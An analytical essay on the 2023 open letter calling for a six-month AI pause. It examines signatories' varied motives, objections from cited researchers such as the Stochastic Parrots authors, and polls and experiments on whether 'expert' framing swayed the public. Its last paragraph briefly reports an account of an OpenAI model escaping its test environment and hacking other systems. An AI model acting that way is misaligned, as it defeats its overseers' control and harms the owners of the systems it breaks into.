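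All the signatories in the MIT study believed AI development was moving too fast, but they gave different reasons. Andrew Barto, the reinforcement learning researcher, complained that no civil engineer would open a new kind of bridge the way AI companies were releasing products. Vardi said that "Doomsday is not upon us" but worried about phishing emails and the loss of white-collar jobs.

Their remedies differed as well. Perilli wanted regulators to be able to examine OpenAI's training data, but did not want the company to stop what it was doing. Barto favoured strong rules for industry that did not restrict research. Vardi and Phillip Isola both raised the idea of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, which would be far more drastic than a six-month pause.

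The study was not peer-reviewed, and Struckman and Kupiec themselves describe the sample as exceptionally small and biased. Only about a quarter of the people they emailed took part, MIT was overrepresented, and signatories with reservations may have been more eager than others to explain themselves. One of the people they quote, a former Microsoft vice-president, had not signed the letter. We therefore can't use the study to estimate what share of the 1,000 signatories, or of the experts among them, wanted a pause. The individual quotations are more reliable, because the interviewees read and approved them. A few are enough to show that some experts signed without agreeing with the main request.

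However, people rarely agree with every line of a text they sign. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, told Kupiec that "You weigh it up", and that on average the letter matched his beliefs. Vice quotes Gary Marcus making a similar point to Reuters: "the letter isn't perfect, but the spirit is right".

The reply works well for signatories who disliked the letter's tone or its talk of human extinction, but less well for those who rejected the pause, which was the letter's main request and part of its title. Besides Baeza-Yates, these included Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, who tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. A headline could accurately report that these people had signed a call for a pause, but readers who took it literally would misunderstand their opinions.

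### The researchers who objected

FLI cited 12 pieces of research in the letter. By 31 March, four researchers had objected to the use of their work, Reuters reported. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of ever larger language models. Mitchell, who used to oversee research on AI ethics at Google, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also accused FLI of treating questionable ideas as given and of promoting priorities that benefited its own supporters. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called some of the letter's claims "unhinged".

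The fourth was Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut. She had argued in a paper that AI systems already in use could affect decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. She thought AI could make those risks worse without reaching human-level intelligence.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. That is a fair account of citation, and it answers anyone who thought FLI was presenting the cited researchers as supporters.

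It doesn't address Bender's objection to the sentence itself. FLI had written that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and the first paper it cited was hers. Bender replied on Twitter, in posts that Vice quotes, that the harms she and her coauthors described "have never been about 'too powerful AI'". They had written about the concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the environment and to the supply of reliable information. The citation makes sense if existing language models count as human-competitive, but Bender and her coauthors considered that hype.

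They said so in a joint statement with another coauthor, Angelina McMillan-Major. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with several of FLI's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but saying these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". Gebru's research institute, DAIR, published a summary, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which calls for regulation focused on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Gebru complained that FLI wanted to pause the training of later systems while ignoring the harm that GPT-4 was already doing.

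The letter did not cite its other critics, who included LeCun. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called some of the letter's questions about AI replacing humanity "nonsense". He accepted that the long-term concerns were valid, but said that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. He also expected the hype to make companies lock down their models further, which would make security problems harder to fix.

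Many of these critics had more in common with the signatories than it seemed from the argument about the letter. Winfield signed it, but he was angry about the pay and treatment of content moderators in poorer countries, which is close to what Gebru and her coauthors wanted regulators to address. Vardi wanted to deal with the "clear and present danger" rather than doomsday. Both men disagreed with the critics less about which harms mattered than about whether to support a letter that emphasised other harms.

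Some of the cited researchers supported the letter. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Reuters that it was sensible to consider events that seem unlikely but would be devastating. Four objectors and one supporter do not show how the cited researchers split overall, because reporters tend to seek out critics.

Two days after newspapers ran headlines saying that experts urged a pause, Reuters headlined this story "AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research". It applied the label "experts", just as correctly, to critics of the campaign. "Disown" was a poor choice of verb because the four researchers had never supported the campaign. The reporter did say in the first sentence that there were four of them.

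Neither the letter nor the objections to it could show what most AI experts thought, because nobody had asked the experts who neither signed nor objected. Some writers treated the letter as if it showed this. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites it as evidence that leading AI experts worried about the pace of development, and says that "over 33,700 experts" had signed. The MIT interviews support the point about pace, but the number counts everyone on the list, not just experts.

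A survey is better evidence of what experts think than a list of signatures, because it doesn't depend on who chooses to sign. Pew Research Center's survey, published two years after the letter, reported that AI experts and the American public had very different expectations of AI, but that both worried about too little regulation. That worry is closer to what the signatories had in common than to a demand for a six-month pause.

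### Whether the label moved the public

Pollsters began asking Americans about a pause within a week of the letter's release. In the polls below, they never described the signatories as "AI experts", but in some they told respondents that technology leaders had signed, which is the closest these polls come to testing the label.

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that "More than 1,000 technology leaders" had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. 41% chose the first answer, presumably "strongly support", 28% chose the second, "somewhat support", and 13% were opposed. In *New survey*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the poll, one commenter objected that the question gave only the case for a pause and probably pushed people towards supporting it.

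YouGov tested this a few days later by randomly giving 1,000 people one of three versions of the question. One did not mention the letter, one repeated the original wording, and one added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks. Later in April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults, telling them only that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed.

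| Poll (2023) | What people read about the letter | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | more than 1,000 technology leaders signed | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | nothing | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | more than 1,000 technology leaders signed | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | the same, plus the critics' view | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | some technology leaders signed, others disagreed | 51% | 25% |

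YouGov's randomised test is the only fair comparison here. Support was 57% when the question didn't mention the letter and 61% when it did. With about 333 people per version, the margin of error on that difference is roughly seven or eight points, so the real effect could be zero or as large as ten points. Even a real effect might not come from the signatories, because the version that mentioned the letter also mentioned the risks they feared.

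The same wording got 69% in YouGov's first poll and 61% in its second, a bigger difference than the one between wordings. For the second poll, YouGov changed the order of the questions and surveyed only citizens, and public opinion may also have shifted a little in the week between the polls. Any of these could explain the drop, and none involves how the question described the signatories.

This makes the lower figure from Rethink Priorities hard to interpret. Its researchers suggested that their more neutral wording might explain it, which is plausible. But they also used a different pool of respondents, 20% of whom chose a neutral answer, which does not appear in YouGov's results. Among people who took a side, 67% supported a pause in the Rethink Priorities poll, compared with 75% in YouGov's version with the critics' view. These figures don't show how much of the gap comes from replacing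 "more than 1,000" with "some". More Americans supported a pause than opposed one, whichever wording the pollsters used.

Experiments on other AI questions and other policies suggest that a messenger's expertise makes little difference. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, positive messages raised people's view of that effect by about 21 points and negative ones lowered it by about 29. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes, a preference for fridges that use AI. However, the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority.

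*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes a cleaner test with 1,601 people, on policies such as geoengineering. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same argument for it, but some were told that a policy expert wrote it, some were told that an AI wrote it, and some were told nothing about the author. The labels did not change how much the argument persuaded people.

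Each of these experiments involved a single author or source, whereas "1,000 AI experts" suggests that a whole field agrees, which may be more persuasive. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for beneficial uses of AI. It is uncertain whether this would also increase support for a pause. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI research has unintended consequences. That could make them trust AI experts less, or take the experts' warnings more seriously.

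Famous names may matter more to some people than expertise does. *Two-thirds of the Public Want to Pause Development of AI* (Wodecki, 2023) reports a survey in six countries in which about 25% of people said they trusted the letter more because Musk had signed it. They may have misjudged what persuaded them, and trusting the letter more doesn't mean they changed their minds about a pause.

In focus groups in July 2026, warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In August the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and participants found the risks much more plausible. The groups were small and the researchers did not assign the messages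 at random, but the real incident seems to have persuaded people more than the famous names did.
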